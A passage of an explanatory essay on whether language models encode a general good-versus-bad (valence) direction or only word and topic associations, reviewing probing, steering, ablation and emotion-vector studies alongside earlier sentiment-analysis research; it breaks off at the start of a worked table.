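# Do language models represent good and bad in general, or only the words and topics that go with them?

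## What the question means and what each answer predicts

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. The sentences "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program" and "I just got rejected from my dream PhD program" share nearly all their words, but the model's predictions lean towards words like "congratulations" after the first and "sorry" after the second. Something inside the model must therefore differ between the two. It could be a general signal for good and bad, which would respond in the same way to a clean biopsy or a pay rise as to the acceptance. Or it could be only a trace of the word "rejected", which tends to come before condolences in ordinary text.

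In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) tested three small models on this pair and others like it, and pointed out that a model that only recognises the word "rejected" could produce the same measurements as one that represents good and bad news in general. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to monitor a model's internals, because a detector that responds only to the word "rejected" will miss bad news that doesn't use it.

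### Good, bad and merely emotional

Valence is how good or bad something is for someone, on a scale from very negative to very positive. The term comes from psychology, where researchers still disagree about how many dimensions emotion has. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* mentions theories with as many as 27 dimensions, and describes valence and arousal as perhaps the two most widely accepted.

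Sentiment is the valence a text expresses, as in a favourable or unfavourable review. It usually matches whether the event described is good or bad for the speaker. But "My contract ends on Friday and they haven't renewed it" expresses little feeling, though the event is bad for the speaker. Single words also have a valence, meaning how pleasant people find them. Psychologists have collected ratings for 13,915 English words, and *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) uses these ratings as its standard. A pleasant word can report bad news, as "positive" does in one of Venkatesh's sentences: "My biopsy results came back positive and I need further treatment."

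Salience means only that something emotionally significant is present, whether good or bad. Arousal is the intensity of an emotion, from calm to agitated, as distinct from its valence. (Psychologists draw a finer line here: as *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* explains, a strong emotion can be low in arousal. Deep grief can be very quiet.)

An acceptance and a rejection are both salient, so "emotional versus neutral" is a different contrast from "good versus bad". Suppose a model represents each sentence with two numbers, valence first and salience second. The acceptance gets (1, 1), the rejection gets (−1, 1), and a neutral sentence about receiving an email gets (0, 0). Acceptance minus neutral is (1, 1), an equal mix of valence and salience. Acceptance minus rejection is (2, 0), which is valence alone. A classifier can therefore separate emotional texts from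 neutral ones perfectly using only salience, with no information about whether the news was good or bad.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with animals. If a neuron fires more when a reward is coming, its activity may track the reward's value or only its salience, meaning that something important is about to happen. *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* addresses this by using unpleasant outcomes as well as pleasant ones. Activity that goes up for one and down for the other may track value, while activity that goes up for both seems to track salience. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) makes a related distinction in language models, between detecting that a text is emotionally significant and identifying which emotion it conveys.

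### Where a model could keep the difference

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, then looks up each one in an embedding table that holds one fixed vector (a list of numbers) per token. The vector for "rejected" is the same in "I just got rejected" and in "The court rejected the charges against me", where the news is good. So any valence in the embedding table can only be the valence of words.

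The model then adds context through a stack of layers, about sixteen to fifty in most of the models discussed here. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a second part that works on each token separately. Both parts read the token's current list of numbers, compute something from it, and add the result back to the list. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. A token's activation at a given layer is its list of numbers in the residual stream at that layer. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

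An activation with 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Much of the research on valence starts from the hypothesis that models represent properties as directions in this space, so that moving a point along one of these directions makes a property stronger or weaker. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) uses sentiment as a test case for this hypothesis. A valence direction, if there is one, is a direction along which texts are ordered from negative to positive.

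Two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Suppose the activation at the last token is (4, 3) for the acceptance, (1, −1) for the rejection and (2, 1) for the neutral email. Acceptance minus rejection is (3, 4). That vector has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by the length gives u = (0.6, 0.8), a unit vector, which keeps the direction and has length 1. To project an activation onto u, multiply the matching entries and add them up:

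- acceptance: 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8
- neutral email: 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0
- rejection: 1 × 0.6 + (−1) × 0.8 = −0.2

The three sentences come out in the right order. (The neutral one does not land on zero, and it need not. Only the order and the distances count.)

With real models, researchers subtract the mean activation on bad texts from the mean on good texts, then divide the difference by its length to get a direction. Averaging over many sentences removes what is peculiar to one sentence, but keeps anything that accompanies valence throughout the set. If the good sentences are full of "accepted", "won" and "promoted", the direction will reflect those words along with any general signal of valence, and the calculation cannot separate the two.

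### What the methods can and cannot show

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its shortcomings. The simplest probes project the activations onto a single direction and label the input good if the result is above a threshold, such as 2.0. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but not which cue the probe picked up or whether the model uses that cue.

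A probe can read a property from a model's activations even when the model doesn't use that property to answer. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a mid-sized Google model, and broke the model's activations down into thousands of smaller features. Some features mattered both to the probe and to the model's own answer, and deleting these flipped 13 to 27% of its true-or-false answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision models that count objects, a probe can read the count well at some places in the final layer where changing the activations no longer affects the answer. It also reports places in the middle layers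 where changing the activations flips the answer even though a probe finds little there.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which of them change the output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure: a researcher saves the activations from one prompt, runs the model on a second, similar prompt, and overwrites chosen activations with the saved ones. If copying one layer from the acceptance run into the neutral run produces congratulations, that layer's activations were enough to produce them. Copying from the neutral run into the acceptance run tests whether the model needs that layer's original activations to produce congratulations. The two tests can disagree, because a backup component can preserve the output when the main one is overwritten. Patching can pick up any difference between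 the prompts, including the word "accepted". *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proves for idealised cases that patching can also miss effects that appear only when two components change together. In the one real circuit where the paper measures such an effect directly, it was small.

Steering adds a direction to the activations during a run, so that h becomes h + αu, with α setting the strength. With α = 3, the neutral email moves from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4), and its projection rises from 2.0 to 5.0, just past that of the acceptance. If the reply then turns warm, the later layers respond to that direction, but the model may not rely on it in ordinary reading. A strong push can create activations that no real text would produce, and Tigges and colleagues were wary of steering for this reason, though they used it. A direction that only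 made cheerful words more likely would also pass this test.

Directional ablation removes the part of the activations that lies along one direction, u: h becomes h − (h·u)u, where h·u is the projection. The acceptance loses 4.8 times u and ends up at (1.12, −0.84). The rejection ends up at the same point, so in two dimensions nothing distinguishes them, but in thousands of dimensions a good deal may still do so. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) describes an experiment on the model Qwen3-4B in which a sentiment probe scored 0.909 before a valence direction was removed and a new probe scored 0.907 afterward, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The drop is tiny, though larger than the drop from removing random directions. Ablation is better at showing that a model depends on a direction. If the model judges sentiment worse without that direction, but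 no worse without a random one, it was using something along that direction.

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Researchers can find it without labels for good and bad. They often compute it from emotion vectors, each of which is the average activation on texts about one emotion minus the average over all emotions. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, built vectors for 171 emotions in six versions of Google's Gemma 2. The first component accounted for 27 to 32% of the variation among them, and its correlation with people's valence ratings, available for 45 of the emotions, was between .71 and .78. So the emotion vectors differ most along a direction that roughly corresponds to valence. This result depends on which emotions and texts the researcher includes, though,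 and the model may make little use of that direction.

### Three answers

If models have a general valence direction, texts about an acceptance letter, a benign biopsy and a renewed contract should all move activations the same way along it, and later layers should use that direction when they produce a reply. The weaker form of this claim is that one direction orders texts on every subject from bad to good, and the stronger form adds that the model uses that direction. Probes and principal components can provide evidence about the weaker form, but testing the stronger form requires intervening on the activations.

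If models have only word and topic associations, their separate reactions to good and bad things share no common signal. The reactions would come from lexical features, which are internal signals set off by particular words regardless of their meaning in context, and topical features, which are set off by a subject, such as university admissions, regardless of the outcome. The model would have learned many separate associations, such as "rejected" with "sorry" and "biopsy" with worry. Finding a valence direction would not refute this view. If the vectors of pleasant words already lie to one side in the embedding table, averaging over texts full of pleasant words will yield a direction that orders texts by valence quite well but only tallies their words.

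The remaining view is that no single signal in the model corresponds to valence. A model may have several overlapping signals, perhaps one for good outcomes, another for bad ones and another for salience, which averaging combines. Or it may have a signal broader than valence. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue for a single axis that covers both what is good and what is true. They say that altering the value signal should change the model's factual answers if value and fact share machinery, and should barely affect them if they don't.

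| Test | General valence direction | Word and topic associations | Several signals, or a broader one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic fixed, outcome reversed | Good and bad versions move opposite ways along one line | Topical features stay put; lexical features still separate the versions, because the words differ | Good and bad versions differ, perhaps at different layers or along different lines; salience rises for both |
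| Word frequency matched | The separation remains | The separation shrinks if frequency was the cue, and remains if the cue was the words themselves | The part due to valence remains; any part due to frequency goes |
| Emotional words removed | Good and bad situations still separate | The separation falls towards chance | Some signals survive better than others; salience may outlast the distinction between good and bad |
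| A word negated ("not rejected") | The projection moves towards positive | The projection stays where the word alone would put it | Valence shifts while salience stays; a signal for truth or agreement may react to "not" itself |
| Domain changed | The same direction works without refitting | The direction works only as far as the two domains share vocabulary | Transfer is partial; a broader signal carries over even to questions of fact |

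Some rows can settle much more than others. Holding the topic fixed rules out features that track the topic, but not features that track particular words, since "accepted" and "rejected" are still different words. Word frequency needs its own control because activations probably reflect how common words are. If the good words in a test set are more common than the bad ones, a signal for common words will look like a signal for valence. Hollowell removes the directions that dominate in emotionally neutral text for a similar reason, though he did not measure what those directions contain.

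Negation is a less clear test than it seems, because "I was not rejected" is weaker good news than "I was accepted". Negating "I was rejected" should therefore move even a perfectly general signal of good and bad towards positive, but not fully reverse it.

Removing the emotional words tests the association view more severely, but it is harder to do properly. The rejection might become "The envelope from the department was thin, and I put the campus map in the bin." A reader knows at once what happened. A model might also link thin envelopes with rejection because the two often appeared together in its training text, in which case the test has not ruled out an association with a phrase. A defender of the association view can always broaden it from words to phrases to whole situations. But if the model responds to good and bad situations whatever the wording, the two views differ little except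 on whether those responses share a direction. The association view is therefore worth testing in its narrower form, in which the signal follows particular words and subjects.

Different answers can also hold at different layers of the same model. Hollowell built emotion vectors from the embedding table alone, before any layer had run, and they already correlated at .48 to .51 with people's valence ratings. That correlation can only come from the words themselves. In later layers, context can change how the model represents a word. Tigges and colleagues ran the text "You never fail. Don't doubt it" through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, and found that words such as "fail" and "doubt" are represented as negative in the first couple of layers and as positive a few layers later. Results from a probe on that model's first layers would favour the association view, while results from later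 layers would favour a signal that follows meaning. The depth also varies between models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports that Gemma-4-E4B encodes valence in its early layers, while Apertus-8B builds it up gradually through the late ones.

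## The case for a general valence direction

Language models may learn to keep track of how things are going for people, even though developers don't train them to do so. Most of their training text is by and about people, and what a person says or does next depends a good deal on how things have just gone for them. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of a study of its model Claude, gives the example of an angry customer, who writes a different message from a satisfied one. A model that represents how the customer feels will predict the message better, and the summary calls forming such representations "a natural strategy" for a system that predicts human text.

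A model that tracks feelings with a single signal needs fewer associations than one that links events to reactions directly. Suppose the training text contains 100 kinds of good or bad event and 100 kinds of reaction, such as congratulations, condolences, complaints and sulking. Linking every event to every reaction takes 100 × 100 = 10,000 associations. If each event instead feeds one shared signal, and each reaction depends on that signal, 200 links are enough. This signal also helps with rare cases. The training text may contain hardly any condolences over a collapsed beehive, but once the model represents the collapse as bad for the beekeeper, it can use the links it has already learned from the signal to reactions.

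This arithmetic overstates the case for a general valence signal. People react differently to a death and to a parking fine, though both are bad, so a model needs more than valence to predict their reactions. A model with billions of parameters also has room for many separate associations. The argument is therefore a reason to look for a general signal, but evidence that one exists has to come from inside the models.

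### The sentiment neuron

*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) gave an early sign that prediction alone could produce such a signal. The paper describes a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, trained only to predict the next byte (roughly one letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The reviews had no labels marking them as favourable or unfavourable. Yet one of the network's 4,096 units tracked sentiment so well that a threshold on that unit alone sorted IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all the units.

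The unit also affected what the network wrote. When Radford and colleagues fixed it at a positive value, the network wrote reviews like "Best hammock ever!", and when they fixed it at a negative value, it wrote complaints with some favourable sentences mixed in.

This striking result is weaker evidence for a general signal than it looks. A classifier based on counts of words and short phrases scored 91.87% on the same film reviews, less than half a percentage point below the unit. On Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, a classifier built on the whole network did slightly worse than one built on short word sequences (95.22% against 95.64%). Radford and colleagues suggested that a network trained only on product reviews was insensitive to things like hospitality and atmosphere. Product reviews are also evaluative throughout, which makes sentiment unusually useful for predicting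 their text. It might be less useful for predicting general text.

### One line through a few dozen adjectives

Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in transformers trained on general text. They first reported the work in 2023 and published a revised version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, in 2024. Most of their experiments used models with no more than 2.8 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

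They began with toy film reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", where the model should continue with a word like "great". In other versions the adjective and verb were negative, and the model should continue with a word like "terrible". Write aₓ for the activation at the adjective in prompt x, P for the set of positive prompts and N for the set of negative ones. Tigges and colleagues computed a direction from these activations in five ways:

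- Mean difference, the method introduced earlier, is (1/|P|) Σ aₚ − (1/|N|) Σ aₙ.
- k-means sorts all the activations into two clusters, without using the labels, and takes the difference between the cluster centres: c₁ − c₀.
- Logistic regression finds a vector of weights w for which 1/(1 + exp(−w·aₓ)) is close to 1 on positive prompts and close to 0 on negative ones. The direction is w/‖w‖.
- Principal component analysis (PCA) takes the first principal component of all the aₓ, again without labels.
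- Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the unit vector θ that gives the most control over the model's output.

DAS needs more explanation. It pairs a positive prompt with a negative one and swaps only the part of each activation that lies along θ, so that aₚ becomes aₚ − (aₚ·θ)θ + (aₙ·θ)θ, and the reverse for aₙ. The model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. After the swap, a good θ should raise the logit of the answer that fits the swapped-in value and lower the logit of the original answer. DAS adds up this difference over all the prompts and adjusts θ until the total is as large as possible:

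θ = argmax Σₓ [logit(swapped-in answer) − logit(original answer)], with ‖θ‖ = 1.

Unlike the other four methods, which use only the activations, DAS also uses the model's output, so it can find a direction that affects the prediction even if the activations vary more along another direction. But it can also fit quirks of the training prompts, or produce activations that ordinary text would never produce. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge both risks.

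To compare two directions they used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of the two unit vectors: 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the first layer of Pythia-2.8b, the largest of their main models, the cosines among the five directions ran from .70 (DAS and PCA) to .999 (logistic regression and mean difference). None had a cosine above .02 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues concluded that the five are noisy approximations of one direction. The agreement is looser in some of the other models they tried, as the cosines between the DAS direction and the rest show:

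| Model | k-means | Logistic regression | Mean difference | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8b | .82 | .86 | .86 | .70 |
| GPT2-small | .73 | .87 | .87 | .80 |
| Qwen-1.8B | .59 | .80 | .80 | – |
| StableLM-3B | .30 | .69 | .69 | .55 |
| Gemma-2B | .55 | .51 | .63 | – |

Directions with a cosine of .30 are about 73 degrees apart, so it is hard to call them the same. All five methods also used the same few dozen adjectives. Their agreement shows that the choice of method matters little in some models, but it doesn't show whether the direction is related to any other text.

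Clusters fitted to the adjectives also sorted verbs like "enjoyed" and "hated" perfectly in nearly every layer of GPT2-small. They sorted adverbs in a sentence about a traveller no better than chance at the embedding table, but with 84% accuracy at the sixth layer. On ordinary web text, Tigges and colleagues took the tokens with the most extreme projections in GPT2-small and asked GPT-4 to label them. The labels matched the sign of the projection 81 to 91% of the time, depending on the method. However, a list of pleasant and unpleasant words would also do well on all of these tests.

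Negation is harder to explain with a word list, because a fixed reaction to a word such as "doubt" would not change sign when the word is negated. Tigges and colleagues wrote 27 texts in which a negation reverses a word's meaning, like the "You never fail" text described earlier, and compared the projection at the negated word after the first and tenth layers of GPT2-small. The projection changed sign between those layers in all 27 texts with the logistic regression direction and in 96% with the DAS and k-means directions. The 2023 version of the paper also gives 89% for mean difference and 78% for PCA.

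Some of GPT2-small's neurons (the individual units in the part of each layer that works on one token at a time) write strongly along the sentiment direction. Tigges and colleagues found that one of them responds to "hesitate" after a negation, another to negative words after contractions like "didn't", and another to "but" after "not bad". Each neuron responds to a very local phrase pattern, but they all write along the same direction. A model can therefore have both a shared direction and a large collection of word associations, with the associations supplying the signal and the direction carrying it to later layers.

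### From toy sentences to real reviews

If a direction represents sentiment in general, it should control the model's answers on real sentences even when it was fitted to toy ones. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of critics' one-sentence film reviews. They took reviews and phrases that Pythia-1.4b classified correctly, grouped them into 460 pairs of equal length, and swapped the activations within each pair along one direction in one layer. They then counted how often the model's answer changed between "Positive" and "Negative".

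| Direction fitted to toy adjectives | Toy reviews: answers flipped | Real reviews: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| PCA | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

(The figures for mean difference and PCA appear only in the 2023 version. Each figure is for the layer where the method worked best, which flatters all of them a little.)

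Tigges and colleagues call the DAS figure remarkable. A direction learned from a handful of adjectives in a fixed template flipped half the verdicts on real reviews, which is hard to explain unless the model represents both kinds of text partly in the same way. The answer words also changed, from "great" and "terrible" to "Positive" and "Negative", so DAS can't simply have learned to promote particular words.

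The simpler directions flipped far more answers than a random direction did, but still only between one in eight and one in six. They shifted the model's preference between the two answers by 18 to 31% of a full reversal. Later studies mostly use mean differences and principal components because they are easy to compute, and it would be a mistake to credit those directions with the control that DAS achieved. When Tigges and colleagues made DAS more flexible by letting it use two or three dimensions instead of one, the share of real reviews it flipped fell to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively.

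Tigges and colleagues usually got the best transfer to real reviews when they fitted and swapped the direction near the middle of the model. If the direction came only from the embedding table, it would probably work best in the first or last layer. They speculate that models form abstract concepts in the middle layers and that sentiment is one of them. This fits the adverb result, where the sorting was also best halfway through. The peak could also occur because the middle layers have already combined words into phrases and later layers can still use the result, which would help even if the direction only tracked a tally of words.

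The study's strongest result comes from removing the direction. In Pythia-2.8b, Tigges and colleagues replaced each activation's component along the DAS direction with its average value, at every token and layer. They used real reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62%, where chance is 50%. Doing the same to random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. On IMDB reviews, most of which are several sentences long, removing the direction reduced accuracy from 100% to 57%. In these tests, the model clearly used something along that direction to classify reviews and had little else it could use.

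### Commas and names

Tigges and colleagues gave a model short stories in which one person loves parties, another hates them, and both are invited to a gala. The text ends with "Jack feels very", and the model has to choose between "excited" and "nervous" based on what the story said about Jack. They found that some of the information the model used to choose was at the commas.

Researchers swapped "loves" and "hates", then restored the original information at selected tokens and measured how far the preference between "excited" and "nervous" moved. They kept the attention pattern fixed so that the model couldn't shift attention to other tokens. Restoring the words before each comma moved the preference by 38%, restoring only the commas and full stops moved it by 37%, and restoring everything moved it by 75%. So about half of the effect of "loves" or "hates" reached the answer through punctuation.

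In a variant where each preference was its own sentence, the full stop's effect relative to that of the sentence before it grew with distance, from 0.29 times with no text in between to 1.15 times with 22 intervening tokens about a hat. When Jack's name came up again at the end, the model copied information from the comma after his preference to the name and to the word "feels", and from there to the final token.

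Results were similar on real reviews. Removing the DAS direction only at commas lowered accuracy from 100% to 82%, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Tigges and colleagues also replaced the entire activation at each comma with the average comma activation, which removes whatever else the model had stored there. Accuracy fell by 19 points instead of 18, so almost everything at the commas that was useful for this task lay along the DAS direction.

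A comma is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so this signal can't be a lexical feature of the comma itself. It might still be a copy of the model's response to "loves", carried along the sentence and linked to the right person. That takes more than a bag of words, since the model has to keep Jack's feelings separate from Carl's, but it doesn't require representing good and bad beyond words like "loves".

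### 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known recent evidence comes from a much larger model and from text that leaves out the obvious words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time. They listed 171 emotion words, from "blissful" to "worthless", and had the model write short stories about characters feeling each emotion. It wrote 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, such as a student learning that a scholarship application has failed, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers instructed the model never to use the emotion word or a direct synonym.

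They then ran the stories back through the model and built a vector for each emotion word by averaging each story's activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They subtracted the average over all 171 emotions from each vector. To clean the vectors further, they ran the model on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that account for half of the variation in its activations, and removed those components from every vector.

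The subtraction works because every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is the sum of a topic part t and an emotion part e. The average for one emotion is then t̄ + e, and the average over all emotions is t̄ + ē. Subtracting the second from the first leaves e − ē, which has no topic part. The neutral dialogues then remove features that vary in text regardless of its emotional content.

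The two cleaning steps leave in whatever accompanies an emotion from topic to topic, which can include vocabulary. For example, in two of the five sample stories about nervousness, the character wipes sweaty palms on jeans, and neither step would remove that detail.

The design also separates feelings from events, because each topic appears with every emotion. In one story about calm, a man learns that his surprise party has been cancelled and reflects that this "works out fine". The vectors therefore reflect how the character feels about the event, and only indirectly how good or bad it is for him. Those feelings are close to valence, but a model could represent one well and the other badly.

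The recipe makes no reference to good or bad, but the first principal component of the 171 vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounted for 26% of the variation among the vectors, and Sofroniew and colleagues found that it correlated at .81 with human valence ratings for 45 of the words. The second component accounted for 15% of the variation and correlated at .66 with arousal ratings. The arrangement of the vectors was also fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

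A correlation of .81 is high for a component that no one fitted to the ratings. Over those 45 words, the ratings and the component share about two-thirds of their variance (.81² ≈ .66). Valence is the largest single difference between emotions in this model, but about three-quarters of the variation among the vectors lies along other directions.

### From stories to choices

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They listed 64 activities, some appealing, some neutral and some repugnant, and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pair, presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess. Here, an activity gains points when the model chooses it over another. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data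 into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

Next they measured how strongly each emotion vector was active while the model processed the description of each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at .71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −.74. So vectors built from stories about fictional characters could predict which activities an AI assistant would choose, even though the stories had nothing to do with such choices.

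To test for a causal effect, they steered the model on the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's Elo score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, if the model had chosen equally often between two activities, it would choose one of them about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain, or about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. They repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The better a vector had predicted preferences without steering, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of .85.

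This result extends well beyond film reviews, but the experiment used 35 separate emotion vectors for steering, not a single valence direction. The vectors may affect preferences through a component they share, or each may have its own effect. "Hostile" is less pleasant than "blissful", but it also describes a feeling towards somebody, and that may make the model less likely to choose a task that seems hostile.

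Another concern is that steering may only promote certain words. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), raters scored the valence of text steered towards joy at 7.29 on a ten-point scale, and that of text steered towards anger at 1.08. But the angry text was barely coherent (2.43 out of 10), and roughly 40% of its recognisable tokens were swear words.

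Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, avoid both problems. They used a single valence direction pooled over several emotions. To compute it, they took the mean difference between short first-person passages about four pleasant states, such as relief and serenity, and four unpleasant ones, such as dread and weariness, then removed the ten main components of neutral text. In the main experiment, the model described two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each without steering. The researchers then ran the finished conversation through the model again, steering along the valence direction only while it processed the passages about one zone. They then switched the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

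The visible words were the same in every condition, so vocabulary could not explain a change in the choice. The conditions differed in the model's stored record of the earlier tokens, which attention reads from. Positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone, negative steering made it less likely, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The result was robust in five of seven open models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

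The effect was about the same size when the passages described somebody else's visit, and when Berg and Kaiser asked what a third person, who had been to neither zone, would choose. The model seems to have treated the zone itself as good or bad for anyone. Of the results so far, this one comes closest to showing a general valence direction that guides a model's behaviour, because a zone called K7 has no words or topic of its own.

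One result is hard to explain with the argument from prediction, however. Berg and Kaiser also tested earlier versions of one model, OLMo-2-32B. The effect on choices was nearly absent in the base version, which had only learned to predict text, and appeared mainly during a later stage, when the developers trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones. Perhaps prediction produces the representation and later training connects it to choices. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) found a similar valence component in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, so the geometry, at least, doesn't require the later training.

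### What word associations could still explain

Sofroniew and colleagues did not find their geometry surprising. They expected that a simple word-embedding model might show a similar structure if applied to the stories, or even just to the names of the emotions. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tried something similar with stories that another researcher had generated using the same prompt for 12 of the emotions. He represented each story by the average of fixed word vectors, ignoring word order and context. These averages separated each emotion from the other eleven with scores of 0.84 to 0.88 on new topics, where chance is 0.5. Evidently, stories that avoid the word "desperate" still use other words associated with desperation. The geometry is therefore weak evidence for a general direction. Barenholtz says his method does not extend to the steering experiments,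 or to prompts that differ only in a quantity, such as the dose of a painkiller.

The causal experiments have a different limitation. They show how later layers use activation along a direction, but much less about what produces that activation. A model could keep a running tally of pleasant and unpleasant words, adjust it for "not", and store it at commas. The tally would transfer from toy reviews to real ones, and removing it would hurt a model that relied on it, so it could account for nearly everything that Tigges and colleagues observed. Berg and Kaiser put the valence into the model themselves, so their experiment can't show which features of ordinary text would produce it. In the preference experiment, the descriptions of the activities contained loaded words, such as "defraud".

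## The case that models track words and topics

Long before transformers, programs that only counted words could judge fairly well whether a review was favourable. Researchers in sentiment analysis, the field that builds such programs, spent years studying how well word associations predict sentiment and where they fail. Their results make it plausible that a language model's valence direction is a tally of pleasant and unpleasant words, and suggest what kinds of mistakes such a tally would make.

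### Words that change sides

The word "unpredictable" is a criticism when a car review mentions "unpredictable steering", but it may be praise when a film review mentions an "unpredictable plot". *Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down?* (Turney, 2002) uses this example to explain why a program cannot give each adjective one fixed score. Turney's program scored two-word phrases, so that the second word supplied some context. It used a search engine to count how often each phrase appeared within ten words of "excellent" and how often within ten words of "poor". A phrase more closely associated with "excellent" than with "poor" got a positive score, and the program called a review favourable if the average score of its phrases was positive.

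This method sorted 410 reviews with 74% accuracy, where always guessing "favourable" would have given 59%. Accuracy varied by subject, from 84% for cars and 80% for banks to 71% for travel destinations and 66% for films. Turney suggested that a good film often contains unpleasant things. One five-star review of *The Matrix* admired the way a character spoke because it made him seem "even more evil". The phrase "more evil" scored −4.4, and the program classed the review as unfavourable. A holiday can also be disappointing despite good beaches, whereas a car with good parts is usually a good car. Adding up phrase scores measures how pleasant the things in a text are, which can differ from whether the writer had a good experience.

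Programs that learn their scores from labelled reviews have a related problem, because they learn the vocabulary of one subject. *Domain Adaptation for Large-Scale Sentiment Classification* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) contrasts reviews of kitchen appliances, which use words like "sturdy" and "malfunctioning", with reviews of DVDs, which use words like "thrilling" and "hilarious". It defines transfer loss as a classifier's error on one subject after training on another, minus the error of an ordinary classifier trained on the subject it is tested on. *Measuring Praise and Criticism* (Turney and Littman, 2003) had warned that a classifier trained on film reviews would probably do badly on car reviews.

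Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, studied this loss with Amazon reviews, and later researchers used four of their product categories as a standard test. Half the reviews in each category are favourable, so chance is 50%. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) gives results for several classifiers on this test. They sorted kitchen reviews with about 85% accuracy after training on electronics reviews, but only 77 to 78% after training on book reviews. They sorted electronics reviews with 84% accuracy after training on kitchen reviews, but only 73 to 75% after training on book reviews. Each comparison tests the classifiers on the same product category, so the difference can't be due to some products' reviews being harder to sort.

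Other researchers built a separate word list for each setting. Hamilton and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, began with a few seed words whose polarity (positive or negative) does not depend on context. They then used word vectors and a random walk from word to word to spread the seeds' scores to other words. *Detecting Domain Polarity-Changes of Words in a Sentiment Lexicon* (2020) instead starts with a general list and looks for words that change polarity in a particular domain.

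Tigges and colleagues found transfer from toy film reviews to real ones. The two sets differ a good deal in wording but share a subject, so the test was closer to moving from electronics to kitchen appliances than from books to kitchen appliances.

Even a transfer between very different subjects would not rule out word associations, because the method that Blitzer and colleagues used to reduce the transfer loss depends entirely on them. Ziser and Reichart (2016), in *Neural Structural Correspondence Learning for Domain Adaptation*, explain that it relies on "pivot" words, such as "great" and "excellent", which are common in both subjects and keep their polarity. The method trains classifiers on unlabelled reviews from both subjects to predict whether each pivot appears in a review, based on the review's other words. If "sturdy" predicts "great" in kitchen reviews and "thrilling" predicts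 "great" in DVD reviews, the two words get similar representations. A sentiment classifier trained only on labelled kitchen reviews can then recognise "thrilling" as positive. The method reduced the error due to changing subject by an average of 46% compared with a classifier that made no adjustment.

### How counting puts valence into word vectors

The same thing can happen in the word vectors of a language model. Suppose a small, invented collection contains reviews of cars and films, and we count how often each of five adjectives appears near each of four other words:

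| | great | awful | car | film |
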